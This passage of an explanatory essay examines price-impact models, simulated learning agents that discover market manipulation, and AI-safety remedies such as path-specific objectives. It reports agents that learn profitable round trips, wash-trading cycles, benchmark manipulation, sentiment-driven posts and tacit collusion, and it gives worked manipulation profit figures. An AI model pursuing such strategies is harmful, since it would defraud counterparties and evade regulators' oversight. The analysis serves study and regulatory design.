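In the models Lee rules out, the price responds to the speed of each trade separately, and each response then gradually fades. The alternative model first adds up recent trades, giving less weight to older ones, and the price responds to the total along a curve. The pump no longer works, because four purchases of one share and one sale of four add up to almost nothing. Lee proves that when the weights decay as a power of time, a trader cannot profit from its own effect on the price if the response is a square root, or any other curve on which more net buying never lowers the price.

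But this arrangement doesn't fully match the data. If memory fades as one over the square root of time, an order executed ten times as fast has about 1.8 times the impact. That is closer to the evidence than the standard propagator model's factor of 3.2, but Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth report that execution speed makes almost no difference.

*A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2015) does better by modelling the orders behind the price. Its latent order book contains everything people are willing to buy or sell at each price, most of which they haven't yet sent to an exchange. People revise their prices at random, and when a buyer's price meets a seller's, the two trade and leave the book. As a result, very little volume is available near the current price, and it grows in proportion to the distance from that price.

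To push the price up by an amount y, a fast buyer has to use up all the sell orders in between. If L measures how quickly the volume grows, those orders form a triangle of area ½Ly². Buying Q shares therefore raises the price by

y = √(2Q/L)

To double the price rise, a trader has to buy four times as many shares. The speed of buying hardly matters for fast orders, but it matters more for slower ones because other traders have time to refill the order book.

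In this model, buying slowly and selling quickly is a bad idea. After a fast purchase, few people are waiting to buy just below the new price, so a sale makes the price drop steeply. Suppose a trader buys at a constant rate for an hour and then sells at the same rate. If the trading is slow, the price returns to its starting level after 15 minutes of selling. If the trader's rate is ten times the normal rate of trading in the latent book, the price returns to that level in about three minutes. In both cases the trader still holds most of the shares and has to sell them below the starting price. Donier and colleagues prove that no round trip in their model has a positive expected profit, whatever the schedule.

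They expect the simple version to hold for orders that last up to several hours and move the price by only a fraction of a percent. It also assumes the order is too small to change how everyone else behaves. An order large enough to make other people cancel theirs could cause a crash, which the model doesn't cover.

### What the square-root law leaves open

The square-root law covers only metaorders, which go in one direction. The model with the pump and the latent order book both give a square root for such orders, but only the model with the pump allows profitable round trips. We therefore can't use the law to determine whether manipulation is profitable. For that, we would need to measure how the price moves when the same trader reverses direction. Donier and colleagues write that real prices fall faster after a reversal than they rose before it, which supports their model, the latent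 order book.

The fact that so many models rule out manipulation is also weak evidence that it is impossible in real markets. Like Almgren and colleagues, Donier and colleagues require any usable model to rule it out, because they consider it highly implausible that anyone could build a system that reliably extracts money from a market. Without that requirement, a program that uses the model to plan trades would exploit opportunities for manipulation that exist only in the model.

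### An outside position

A trader can profit from moving the price even when every round trip loses money, if it also has an outside position, which is a holding or contract whose value depends on the price. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) describes a 1992 model of this by Kumar and Seppi. In the model, a trader takes a position in a derivative (a contract whose payment depends on the price of something else), then trades the underlying asset to move the price that determines the payment.

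Suppose a trader has a contract that pays the value of 5 million shares at today's closing price. The trader buys 100,000 shares just before the close and sells them the next day. With Almgren and Chriss's numbers, the purchase permanently raises the price by 2.5 cents, and the round trip loses $60,000, as before. But the contract pays $125,000 more, so the trader comes out $65,000 ahead. Whoever is on the other side of the contract pays the extra $125,000.

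A much smaller contract is enough if its payment depends on the prices of trades made just before the close and the trader's own purchases set those prices. The temporary impact of 25 cents then also raises the payment, and the plan breaks even with a contract on about 240,000 shares. The main source of profit is now temporary impact, which is normally only a cost.

The larger contract changes in value by about $4.75 million on an ordinary day, so the other party would probably not notice the missing $125,000.

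In AI safety terms, the contract gives the trader a control incentive over the closing price. The same purchase of 100,000 shares loses money without the contract and makes money with it. A supervisor therefore can't tell whether a trading agent has this incentive from its trades and the market's response alone. The supervisor also has to know what the agent's reward depends on.

The outside position can be the trader's existing holding of the same asset. In *Outsized Arbitrage* (Makarov, 2020), a fund cares about its performance along the way as well as in the long run. When its investment is doing badly, the fund can buy more, which pushes up the price and makes the whole holding look more valuable. This can help the fund get through a period of low prices. The fund benefits only if someone else, such as an investor or a lender, judges it by the price it has moved.

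### Rules that force other people to trade

Sometimes a price change causes other people to do something that benefits the trader who moved the price. Goldstein and Guembel (2008), in *Manipulation and the Allocational Role of Prices*, study companies that use their share price to guide investment. A trader with no information can sell shares, which lowers the price and may lead the company to make a worse investment decision. If it does, the company's actual value falls, and the trader can buy the shares back for less.

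Nicolai and Risteska study a more mechanical response. Some funds follow a published rule that adjusts their holdings to keep volatility near a target, so they have to sell when measured volatility rises. A fund with a 10% target might hold shares worth 125% of its assets when measured volatility is 8%, and 50% when it is 20%.

A trader can cause this by pushing the price up and letting it fall back, which raises measured volatility without changing the price much. The funds then sell, and the trader buys from them at a discount. Once the disturbance is too old to count in the measurement, the funds buy their shares back, and the trader sells at a premium. In Nicolai and Risteska's simplest model, where all impact is temporary and proportional to total trading, the trader's expected profit is

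E = −η Σuₜ² − η Σuₜwₜ

Here uₜ is the trader's order and wₜ is the funds' forced order. The first term is always a cost. The second is a gain when the trader buys while the funds are selling, or sells while they are buying.

Suppose the funds have to sell 100,000 shares and later buy them back, and η is 0.0000025, Almgren and Chriss's value. The trader does best by taking half of each order. It buys 50,000 shares at a 12.5-cent discount and sells them at a 12.5-cent premium, for a profit of $12,500. The plan is profitable overall if triggering the forced sale costs less than $12,500.

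Buying from the funds helps them, because the discount would be 25 cents if the trader didn't buy. The harm comes from causing the sale. Hall's imaginary program Flo had the same incentive.

Without the funds' rule, every round trip in this model would lose money, so a regulator who tested only the impact function would miss the opportunity that the rule creates. Nicolai and Risteska therefore developed a test that uses the published rule and an estimate of price impact to calculate how large the funds can become before a profitable round trip exists. They express this limit as a share of the asset's average daily trading volume.

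In their simulations, the limit on linked holdings was between 0.12 and 0.23 days of volume, depending on the rule. For a fund with $5 billion of daily trading on an exchange, the single-asset rule gave a limit of about $825 million. This figure is cautious because it is the largest size that passed the test in every simulated market condition. When linked holdings equalled a full day's volume, profitable round trips existed in 67% of conditions under the single-asset rule and in 79% to 94% under rules covering several assets. For comparison, they cite a central bank estimate that volatility-targeting and similar strategies manage up to $2 trillion worldwide.

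The danger is greatest in calm markets. If measured volatility rises from 8% to 8.5%, the fund in the earlier example has to cut its holding from 125% of its assets to about 118%, while a rise from 20% to 20.5% cuts it only from 50% to about 49%. A given disturbance also raises measured volatility more when prices are otherwise moving little. A regulator who watches most closely during turbulent periods would therefore be paying less attention when the danger is greatest.

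These results show that an opportunity exists in a model, not that anyone has used it. They also depend on an uncertain estimate of price impact. But Nicolai and Risteska calculate that a profitable round trip may require trading only about 1% of the asset's volume each day, which is small enough to be hard to detect from the price.

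## Do learning agents discover manipulation on their own?

A trader could find an opportunity to manipulate prices by studying a fund's published rules, but a learning agent might find one without anybody looking for it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn the most reward. If manipulation earns the most, the agent may learn to manipulate, even if its developer doesn't know this is possible.

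Learning agents have discovered manipulation in several simulated markets, but researchers supplied more of the strategy in some experiments than in others. In an early example, *Learning Unfair Trading*, Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015) gave an agent nine possible actions. It could buy or sell either of two contracts honestly, do the same with the help of spoofing, or do nothing. The agent could learn when spoofing was profitable, but it didn't have to invent the tactic. In more recent experiments, agents mostly choose only how much to buy and sell.

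### Learning a profitable round trip

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained an agent in their market with curved permanent impact, where a trader can profit by buying slowly and selling quickly. The agent's only inputs were its holding, the time and the current price. It chose how much to trade in each of 20 periods and had to close its position in the 21st. The training method, deep deterministic policy gradient, used one neural network to choose the trades and another to estimate how much reward they would bring. After 500 practice runs, the agent had learned to buy in every period and sell everything at the end.

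Tsaknaki and colleagues compared this agent with a model-based trader, who knew the market's equations but relied on the estimates described earlier, made from 500 or 5,000 orders. The table shows the average profit per round trip over 1,000 test runs, with a starting share price of 1. The last row is for a trader who knew the true values.

| Trader | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
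|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 practice runs | 0.0011 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Model-based trader, 500 orders | −0.5942 | −0.2562 | −0.1071 |
| Model-based trader, 5,000 orders | −0.4082 | 0.0001 | 0.0013 |
| Trader with full information | 0.0048 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |

At medium and low volatility, the agent's profit was too consistent to attribute to chance. At high volatility, it could easily have been luck, but so could the profit of the trader with full information. The high-volatility result doesn't show that the agent failed to learn, because a strategy's expected profit in this model doesn't depend on volatility, and detecting a profit of 0.0005 amid so much noise would take about 30,000 test runs.

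The model-based trader did badly because its estimates were poor. A trader who underestimates temporary impact will trade too much. By the paper's formula, trading the maximum amount in 20 of the 21 periods would cost about 1.35 per round trip, so a few such mistakes outweigh thousands of small gains. With 5,000 orders and low volatility, the estimates were good enough for the model-based trader to earn more than twice as much as the agent.

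The agent had an advantage in this comparison because its reward included the exact temporary cost of every trade, whereas the model-based trader had to estimate that cost from noisy prices.

### What the agent was rewarded for

The agent's reward in each period was

Sₜvₜ − κvₜ²

Here vₜ is the amount bought, Sₜ is the market price and κ sets the temporary impact. The first term rewards the agent for buying and penalises it for selling. The sign is reversed in a trader's cash flow, since buying costs money and selling brings it in. Tsaknaki and colleagues trained the agent on this reward but evaluated it by its cash flow.

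This explains why the agent learned to buy first. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term, it learned to sell first. Both directions are equally profitable in this model, so the mismatch didn't spoil the result. But because the reward encouraged the agent to buy and the rules forced it to sell, it is hard to argue that it bought because it had learned that it could later sell at a higher price.

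The forced sale also explains much of the agent's success. By the paper's formula, a trader who buys the same amount in each of the first 20 periods and sells everything in the last makes a profit as long as each purchase is smaller than about 0.137 units. Such a plan can earn at most about 0.0005, which is what the agent earned. The agent mainly had to learn to keep its trades small.

The profit is also tiny. At medium volatility, the standard deviation of the profit from a single round trip was about 15 times the average, and a fixed cost of roughly 0.02% on each trade would have eliminated the profit. The experiment shows that a learning agent can end up with a manipulative strategy without knowing the market's equations, but it is much weaker evidence that an agent rewarded for profit would invent one.

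### Repeated cycles of buying and selling

In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) trained an agent that had more freedom and made much more money. It played a large institution that started with enough money to buy a quarter of the tradable shares. The market also had 20,000 small traders who herded, meaning they were more likely to buy after the price had risen. Each day the price moved by the square root of net orders and drifted back towards a fixed value, closing about 1% of the gap.

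A neural network with 530 adjustable numbers set how much the institution bought and sold each day. Zhou and colleagues trained it with an evolutionary method. In each of 800 generations, the method tested 40 versions of the network and produced new versions similar to the most successful ones. They scored each version mainly on its total return after 2,000 trading days, or about eight years.

The trained institution bought shares for about 26 days. For the next 38 days it bought and sold at the same time (wash trading), which pushes the price up in this model. It then sold over about 130 days, waited for a month and started again. It completed between 8 and 11 cycles. The average return over 20 test runs was 37.7%, and every run made money. Three simple trading rules, such as buying after the price has risen, all lost money in the same market.

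Zhou and colleagues had trained the network with a bonus for completing cycles, but when they retrained it without the bonus, it still produced 6 to 11 cycles and made a larger realised profit. The network didn't depend on wash trading either. When wash trades no longer affected the price, its return rose slightly, from 36.7% to 39.7%, although it completed fewer cycles.

More surprisingly, the institution's profit hardly depended on how strongly the small traders herded. It averaged between 41% and 53% under both weak and strong herding, with no clear trend. At the scale used in the simulation, the institution's orders were about 140 times as large as the small traders' net orders, so somebody else must have been buying when it sold. The model doesn't specify who. The profit may come mostly from the price formula, which combines square-root impact with exponential fading. Gatheral had shown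 that this combination allows profitable round trips.

To study the cycles, Zhou and colleagues reduced the market to two equations, one for the price and one for the institution's holding, and replaced the neural network with a simple trading rule. With square-root impact, the price goes into a permanent cycle once the institution's capital exceeds about 1.3% of the value of the tradable shares. With linear impact, the permanent cycles disappear. However, the paper doesn't report training an agent under linear impact, so we don't know whether one would find another way to profit. (The paper also contradicts itself on whether linear impact would make a market of small traders alone more stable or less.)

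An institution can still profit below the 1.3% threshold, where the permanent cycles stop. With capital of 1%, the institution reached a best training score of 168%, compared with 312% at 2% and 128% at 10%. If a regulator limited the institution's size until the cycles disappeared, the institution could still profit from its effect on the price, and no regular pattern would reveal it.

### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

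An agent can lose money on its trades and still profit overall if those trades raise the value of something else it holds. *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2019) simulated a market with ten ordinary traders and one manipulator, which also held contracts tied to a benchmark, the volume-weighted average price of all trades. The manipulator could hold at most 10 units of the asset, but its contracts covered 40, so its profit depended more on the benchmark than on its trades.

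This manipulator followed a fixed strategy rather than learning one. It offered to buy at a higher price than it otherwise would, or to sell at a lower one. Shearer and colleagues let it choose among price adjustments of 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, in a market where the average price was about 100,000. They then searched for an equilibrium, in which no trader could do better by switching strategy. In every setting they examined, the manipulator chose 2,500. It lost money on its trades but gained more on its contracts.

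The ordinary traders gained too, because the manipulator was offering them unusually good prices. The people on the other side of the benchmark contracts lost, and they weren't trading in this market. A regulator who checked only how this market's traders were doing would see an improvement.

*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) added strategies produced by deep reinforcement learning. Again, the manipulator did worse in the market and made up for it on the benchmark, at the expense of outsiders. An agent can learn to do this without being told to manipulate if its reward includes the value of contracts tied to the benchmark.

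The incentive is realistic. Zhang (2019) points out that the contracts settled on a benchmark are often much larger than the trades that determine it. People have also acted on such incentives. Shearer and colleagues recount that courts have convicted several parties since 2012 of manipulating LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark that supported more than $300 trillion of loans. LIBOR relied on figures that banks reported themselves, but there have also been allegations of manipulation in benchmarks based on trades, including currency rates in 2014 and an index of US stock market volatility in 2018.

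### Moving the price without trading

Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave an agent a second way to influence prices. Besides choosing how many shares to trade, the agent chose a number between −1 and 1 that set the tone of a social media post, which the language model Llama 3.2 then wrote. A second trading program read a sample of recent posts about once a minute, then bought if the mood was positive and sold if it was negative.

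The agent's reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio since its last action. It had no information about what its two outputs meant. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund on five different days, while both programs traded alongside them.

The agent earned an average of about $803 a day when it could post, 50% more than the roughly $533 it earned when it couldn't. Its profit was higher for seven of the nine assets. Byrd concludes that the agent learned to use its posts to influence the other program's trades.

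The numbers are too noisy to establish this. For most of the assets, the standard deviation of the daily profit was well over $1,000. If we treat the 180 trials in each experiment as independent, the $270 increase is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Both experiments used the same days, so a day-by-day comparison might be more precise, but Byrd doesn't report one.

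The other program's average loss grew by only about $2.50, so the agent can't have taken much of the extra $270 directly from it. When the other program moved the price, the agent may have used the movement to trade on better terms against the replayed orders, which are easy to exploit because they can't react.

The results also come from the same hours of trading the agent had trained on. In an earlier test without the second program, the agent made more than $500 in its training hour but only about $20 in a later half-hour of the same day. The agent might have just as much trouble repeating its success with posts on a new day.

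Despite these weaknesses, the experiment shows that a limit on trading could miss the influence an agent has through its posts. A cap on the price impact of the agent's orders wouldn't restrict those posts, even if they led other people to move the price.

### Several agents learning together

In the experiments above, at most one trader learns at a time. *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's 2026 paper for the European Central Bank's forum, describes simulations by Goldstein, Dou and Ji in which several traders learn at once. They use Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table of the payoff it expects from every action in every situation and updates the table from experience.

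With the basic version, the agents learned to collude by trading less aggressively. With a version that also anticipates future events, they learned to manipulate the price together. After good news raised the asset's value, the agents bought enough to push the price above that value. They then sold to traders who follow price trends, and the price fell back. The agents could not communicate and were not told to cooperate.

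More learning agents can also make it harder for each one to succeed, because their experiments add noise to prices. When Gufler and colleagues put many AI traders in the same market, the traders' profits fell below the theoretical benchmark, and the market became less liquid and less efficient. Results from a market with a single learning agent may therefore overstate what each agent could achieve among many.

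### From simulated to real markets

Goldstein argues that these results should carry over well to real markets because a trading algorithm, unlike a person, cannot recognize that it is in an experiment and change its behavior. This is true of a simple learning algorithm, but such an algorithm will behave the same way in a real market only if that market responds as the experimental one did.

In several of the simulations, the market is easier to exploit than a real one would be. The curved impact in Tsaknaki and colleagues' model guarantees that a profitable round trip exists. The latent order book of Donier and colleagues also produces a square-root law, but the same agent would find no profitable round trip there. Zhou and colleagues' small traders follow the same rule for eight years, however many times the institution repeats its cycle. Byrd suggests replacing the program that reads the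 posts with one that learns, to see when it would start to ignore the posts.

An agent also can't easily practice in a real market. Zhou and colleagues' training involved 32,000 evaluations, each covering about eight years of trading. A firm would have to do most of that in a simulator, and the agent might learn to exploit a simulator flaw that doesn't exist in the market. If it did, the firm would lose money when it used the agent, but the agent's attempts to manipulate could still move prices for everyone else.

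The benchmark studies are the most convincing on this point because their results depend least on the exact shape of price impact. People have also manipulated benchmarks without using learning algorithms.

None of these experiments documents a learning agent manipulating a real market. Market records alone may not show whether this happens because, as Goldstein notes, researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms. The Bank of England's 2025 warning about trading models also described a risk rather than an actual case.

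### Laws that depend on intent

The US definitions of manipulation and spoofing both depend on intent. One reason to require intent is that the same orders can have different purposes. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues compare spoofing with pinging, in which fast traders place orders and cancel them almost at once to find out whether hidden orders exist. Both practices use orders that the trader doesn't mean to carry out, but regulators treat spoofing as illegal, while pinging is only controversial.

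Investigators can look for a human trader's messages or ask what the trader was trying to do, but Byrd's agent has no such purpose to discover. It produces two numbers, which training has adjusted to increase its reward. Goldstein makes a similar point about groups of traders. Regulators look for evidence of communication or intent because they assume that people can't easily coordinate without either. His agents did, so regulators would not find that evidence even though the effect on the price was the same.

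A court could instead ask what the developer intended. However, a developer who trains an agent to make money and never checks how it does so may not have intended any manipulation. A law that punished only intentional manipulation would therefore give developers a reason not to check. But if the law ignored intent, it would also punish a pension fund that moves the price because it has to sell a large stake.

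Another possibility is to examine what the agent gains from moving the price. Shearer and colleagues point out that a simulation lets researchers control whether a trader intends to manipulate. They did this by comparing a trader that could shift its offers to influence the benchmark with one that couldn't. A regulator with access to a firm's agent could also retrain it in a simulated market with and without the contracts. If the agent makes the losing trades only when it has the contracts, the contracts are the reason for them. This test wouldn't work for an agent like the one Tsaknaki and colleagues trained, which has no contracts and profits from the round trip itself.

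## When does limiting influence remove the incentive to manipulate?

A regulator who finds that an agent makes losing trades only because of its contracts could charge the agent for moving the price, cap how far it may move the price, restrict the contracts, or change how their settlement price is calculated. A model with a single trade shows how differently these remedies work. The model is an illustration and doesn't come from the literature.

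### One trade and one contract

An agent buys q shares, which raises the price by kq. Because it buys at worse prices than the starting price, it pays cq² more than the shares are worth. It also has an outside position, a contract that gains h dollars for every dollar the price rises. The agent's profit is

hkq − cq²

Let k and c both be 0.000001, so that buying 100,000 shares raises the price by 10 cents and costs the agent $10,000. If the contract covers 200,000 shares, each share the agent buys adds 20 cents to the contract's value. The agent does best by buying until one more share would cost as much as it adds, which happens at

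q = hk/(2c)

This comes to 100,000 shares. The contract gains $20,000 and the purchase loses $10,000, so the agent makes $10,000.

The agent buys some shares however small the contract is. With a contract on 2,000 shares, it would buy 1,000 shares and make $1. Each share it buys adds the same amount to its gain on the contract, but it loses almost nothing on the first few because the loss grows with the square of the number bought. In a real market, the bid-ask spread would stop manipulation on this scale. If the agent lost an extra cent on every share it bought, it would profit from buying only if the contract covered more than 10,000 shares.

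### Penalties and caps

If the designer subtracts a penalty of β(kq)², proportional to the square of the price movement, the agent buys hk/(2(c + βk²)) shares. A larger β shrinks the purchase but never to zero, because the penalty on a small enough movement is less than the gain from it. Execution cost is also quadratic in this model, so it doesn't prevent the manipulation either.

A penalty of μ dollars for every dollar the price moves, in either direction, works differently. The agent's objective becomes

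(h − μ)kq − cq²

If μ is at least as large as h, every purchase loses money and the agent buys nothing. The penalty cancels the incentive the contract creates, so the designer needs to know how large the contract might be in order to set μ high enough.

If the price movement is capped at m, the contract can gain at most hm. But the agent still buys until it reaches the cap or its preferred amount, whichever comes first.

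The table shows how far the agent moves the price with contracts of three sizes. Each of the settings (β = 1,000,000, μ = 100,000 and m = 5 cents) halves the movement for a contract on 200,000 shares.

| Limit | 20,000 shares | 200,000 shares | 2 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 cent | 10 cents | $1.00 |
| Penalty on the squared movement | 0.5 cents | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| Penalty on the absolute movement | 0 | 5 cents | 95 cents |
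| Cap of 5 cents | 1 cent | 5 cents | 5 cents |

The absolute penalty stops the agent with a small contract but hardly affects the one with a very large contract, while the cap does the opposite.

A cap also reduces the price movement proportionally more than the profit. With the contract on 200,000 shares, an agent that can move the price only half as far still makes $7,500 of the original $10,000, because the last shares it bought without the cap added little profit. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues' simulated institution still profited with less capital than the level at which its price cycles stopped. If the agent can choose its contracts, it can make up for a tight cap by holding more of them. With a contract on 2 million shares, a 5-cent movement is worth $100,000.

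A regulator could impose the absolute penalty without measuring the effect of each order. Because impact in this model is proportional to order size, the penalty amounts to a fixed fee per share, which is 20 cents when μ = 200,000. However, if the regulator bases the fee on average impact and the agent trades when the market is thin, each share may move the price twice as far as average. The regulator would then have to double μ.

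### Honest information has the same effect

Suppose the agent also knows that the share is really worth a dollars more than its current price. Its profit is then

(a + hk)q − cq²

Information about the share's value enters the formula in the same place as the contract. A trader with no contract who knows that the share is worth 20 cents more than its price will buy 100,000 shares, raise the price by 10 cents and make $10,000, just as the manipulator did. Under any penalty or cap that depends only on the price movement, the two traders will still buy the same number of shares and lose the same amount of profit.

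The informed trader moves the price halfway to the share's true value, while the manipulator moves it 10 cents away from that value. A penalty on the distance between the price and the true value would distinguish them, but the designer would have to know the true value to apply it, and would then have no need for the informed trader.

To discourage only the manipulator, the designer has to reduce hk and leave a alone.

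### Finding control incentives in a diagram

Safety researchers look for control incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, with nodes for the agent's decision, its reward and other variables. An arrow from one node to another means that the first affects the second. According to *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022), an agent can have a control incentive over a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision to that variable and then to its reward.

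For the agent with a contract, one such path runs from the purchase to the share price, the contract's value, and then the agent's profit, so the test finds a possible control incentive over the price. It also finds one without the contract, because each purchase raises the price of the shares the agent still has to buy. That incentive is to keep the price low, which most people would consider harmless. The diagram doesn't show whether an incentive is to raise the price or lower it.

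Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, applied a similar test to a system that only answers questions. Suppose someone asks it what a stock's price will be in a week, and it earns a reward if its answer is correct. People who read the answer will trade on it, which affects the price. If the system is widely trusted, predicting that a company will go bankrupt might frighten off investors and cause the bankruptcy, which would make the prediction correct and earn the system its reward.

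Armstrong's proposed remedy is to toss a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets no reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and a machine later compares it with the actual price and gives a reward of 1 or −1. The system can therefore influence the price only when it has nothing to gain from doing so. The coin also makes it possible to measure the price without the system's influence, because that is the actual price when nobody reads the answer.

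### Scoring the agent at a price it did not move

Farquhar and colleagues extend this idea to agents that act in the world. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Their main example is the tastes of people who use a content recommendation system, because a designer would struggle to specify which tastes are desirable. They also list an asset's market price. A designer could easily reward an agent for moving the price, but moving it deliberately may be illegal.

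They keep the agent's ordinary reward but calculate it as if the agent's action hadn't affected the delicate state:

score(x) = U(x, Z(x₀))

Here x is the action, U is the ordinary reward and Z(x₀) is the delicate state as it would have been after a default action x₀. This score is called a path-specific objective because it counts the action's effects along only some paths in the diagram.

In the one-trade model, the default action is to buy nothing. The designer values the contract at the unaffected price, so its value no longer depends on q and the term hkq disappears. An agent with no information about the share then buys nothing, however large its contract. An informed agent still earns its reward, because the rise it predicted would have happened anyway. This method therefore separates information from manipulation, which no penalty on impact can do.

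The difficulty is finding Z(x₀). Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating it by simulating what would happen under a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate state normally changes, or freezing that state at its current value. In a market, freezing the price or treating it as a random walk would remove the incentive to manipulate, but also the reward for a correct forecast. Only simulating the price without the agent's trades would keep that reward.

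Subtracting the agent's estimated impact from the observed price can leave an incentive to manipulate. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the estimate must not depend on anything the agent's action affects, and the agent's trades affect the observed price. In the one-trade model, if the designer underestimates k by 20%, the agent keeps 20% of its original incentive and buys 20,000 shares. If the designer overestimates k by 20%, the agent sells 20,000 shares, because its score now rises when the price falls.

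### Two experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a small game in which an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state, and the agent can change it by pushing the person into the river, which clears the path.

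An agent trained on the ordinary reward pushed the person into the river and earned 10 points. It scored −1 on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted, which deducted 11 points for the push. The designer calculated the other agent's score as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gained nothing, so that agent took the long way and earned 1 point on both measures.

In another version, the agent took a random action 10% of the time and occasionally pushed the person in by accident. When that happened, it took the short way, since the path was clear. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after deductions for the pushes. Farquhar and colleagues consider this desirable, because the agent responds to changes it had no reason to cause. A trading agent could similarly profit from a price that somebody else had moved, but also from one it had moved by mistake.

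The second experiment used a simulation by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, in which neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user. A network earned a point whenever a user clicked on its recommendation. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they had been shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replaced the least successful. A network could therefore do well by making its users' tastes more predictable.

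Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, since building loyalty through good service seemed acceptable. They scored the networks as if tastes stayed at their starting values, followed a simple rule, or developed as they would have under random recommendations. All three methods reduced the change in tastes without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Simulating random recommendations worked slightly better than the other two methods. Each method increased training time by less than 15%.

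Users' tastes still changed. Even a program that made random recommendations changed them somewhat, because users grew more interested in anything they saw. An accurate program changed them faster by showing users the same topics repeatedly, even when it had no incentive to change them.

### What experiments cannot measure

A designer can find the path-specific score for a single decision by experiment. In the one-trade model, the designer could toss a coin each day to decide whether the agent trades, then value the contract at the average closing price on the days when the agent does not trade. This would take many days, because the price also moves for other reasons.

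When the agent makes several decisions in a row, experiments are generally not enough. Suppose the agent buys on Monday and other traders respond by changing their orders. Those orders affect both Tuesday's price, which the designer wants to hold at its no-trade value, and how easily the agent can trade on Tuesday, which the designer wants to count. The designer would need the price from a Tuesday on which the other traders had not responded to the purchase, and the ease of trading from a Tuesday on which they had. No experiment can produce a day with both, because the agent can't both buy and not buy on Monday.

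A simulator can calculate both versions and combine them, as Farquhar and colleagues did. For a trading agent, the result would depend on how the simulator models price impact. For example, the latent order book and the propagator model both reproduce the square-root law, but they predict different price responses when a trader reverses direction.

### No incentive to move the price, and no reason to avoid it

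Farquhar and colleagues stress that removing a control incentive is safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. A user's state might not be stable, for instance, if the articles the user finds most interesting are also radicalising.

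A market price is not stable in this sense, and the one-trade model shows why. The honest trader has no contract and knows that a share is worth 20 cents more than its price. When this trader buys 100,000 shares, the lasting 10-cent rise builds up gradually, so it adds an average of 5 cents to the cost of each share. Temporary impact adds the other 5 cents, so half of c comes from permanent impact.

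If the designer scores the agent at the unaffected price, the permanent half of the cost disappears from the score. The agent now maximises

aq − ½cq²

The agent buys 200,000 shares, twice as many as before, and its score is $20,000. The shares are worth $40,000 more than at the starting price, but the agent has paid $40,000 in execution costs, so its true profit is zero. If permanent impact made up more than half of the cost, the agent would lose money while its score stayed positive.

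The price now moves by 20 cents instead of 10. If the buyer is an informed trader, this brings the price to the share's true value, which other people may welcome. But a fund might be willing to pay 20 cents extra per share for a reason unrelated to the share's value, such as having to replace a holding by a deadline. It would buy the same 200,000 shares and push the price 20 cents away from the true value.

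The size of the problem depends on how fast the agent trades. With Almgren and Chriss's round numbers and an order that takes one day, permanent impact makes up only 5% of the cost (leaving out fixed costs). An agent scored at the unaffected price would trade about 5% more and lose 0.3% of its profit. If the order takes ten days, permanent impact makes up about a third of the cost, because trading more slowly reduces only temporary impact. The agent would then trade about 50% more and lose more than a quarter of its profit.

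One solution is to value only the contract at the unaffected price and charge the agent what it actually pays for its trades. In the one-trade model, this removes the manipulation and leaves honest trading unchanged. But it wouldn't prevent the kind of profitable round trip that Tsaknaki and colleagues' agent learned. The profit from that strategy and the cost of the agent's permanent impact both come from the prices of its later trades, so a designer can't remove the profit by ignoring the agent's effect on those prices without also removing the cost.

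### A volume limit with conditions

Regulators already use several of these remedies. When a US company buys back its own shares, it pushes up a price that its managers usually want to be high. Rule 10b-18 of the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, protects the company from a charge of manipulation based solely on how it made the purchases, provided it meets four conditions each day (SEC, 2022). The company must use only one broker and buy no more than 25% of the share's average daily volume over the previous four weeks. It must not make the day's opening purchase or buy in the last 10 minutes of trading (30 minutes for less-traded shares). It also must not pay more than the highest independent bid or the last independent trade price, whichever is higher.

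The volume condition loosely caps price impact. For a share with a daily volatility of 2%, the square-root law implies that buying 25% of a day's volume raises the price by 0.5% to 1%, though the law is less reliable for orders this large. Once a week, the company may instead make a single block purchase outside the 25% limit. After a market-wide trading halt, the limit temporarily rises to 100%.

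The price condition resembles a baseline because it ties the company to prices set by other people, but the company's earlier purchases may already have affected those prices. If the company buys every share on offer at $50.00 and an unrelated buyer then pays $50.01, the company is allowed to pay $50.01 too.

The rule also restricts its protection while a company is carrying out a merger. When the SEC (2003) revised the rule, it explained that the protection isn't meant for companies with a "heightened incentive to manipulate" their share price. For example, a company might have agreed to pay for an acquisition with $1 billion of its own shares, valued at a particular day's closing price. If the shares trade at $50, raising that closing price by 25 cents saves the company about $5 million. If 5 million shares trade each day, the company could do this within the volume limit at an execution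 cost of about $200,000, using the lower estimate from the square-root law. In the one-trade model, the agreement is an outside position of 20 million shares.

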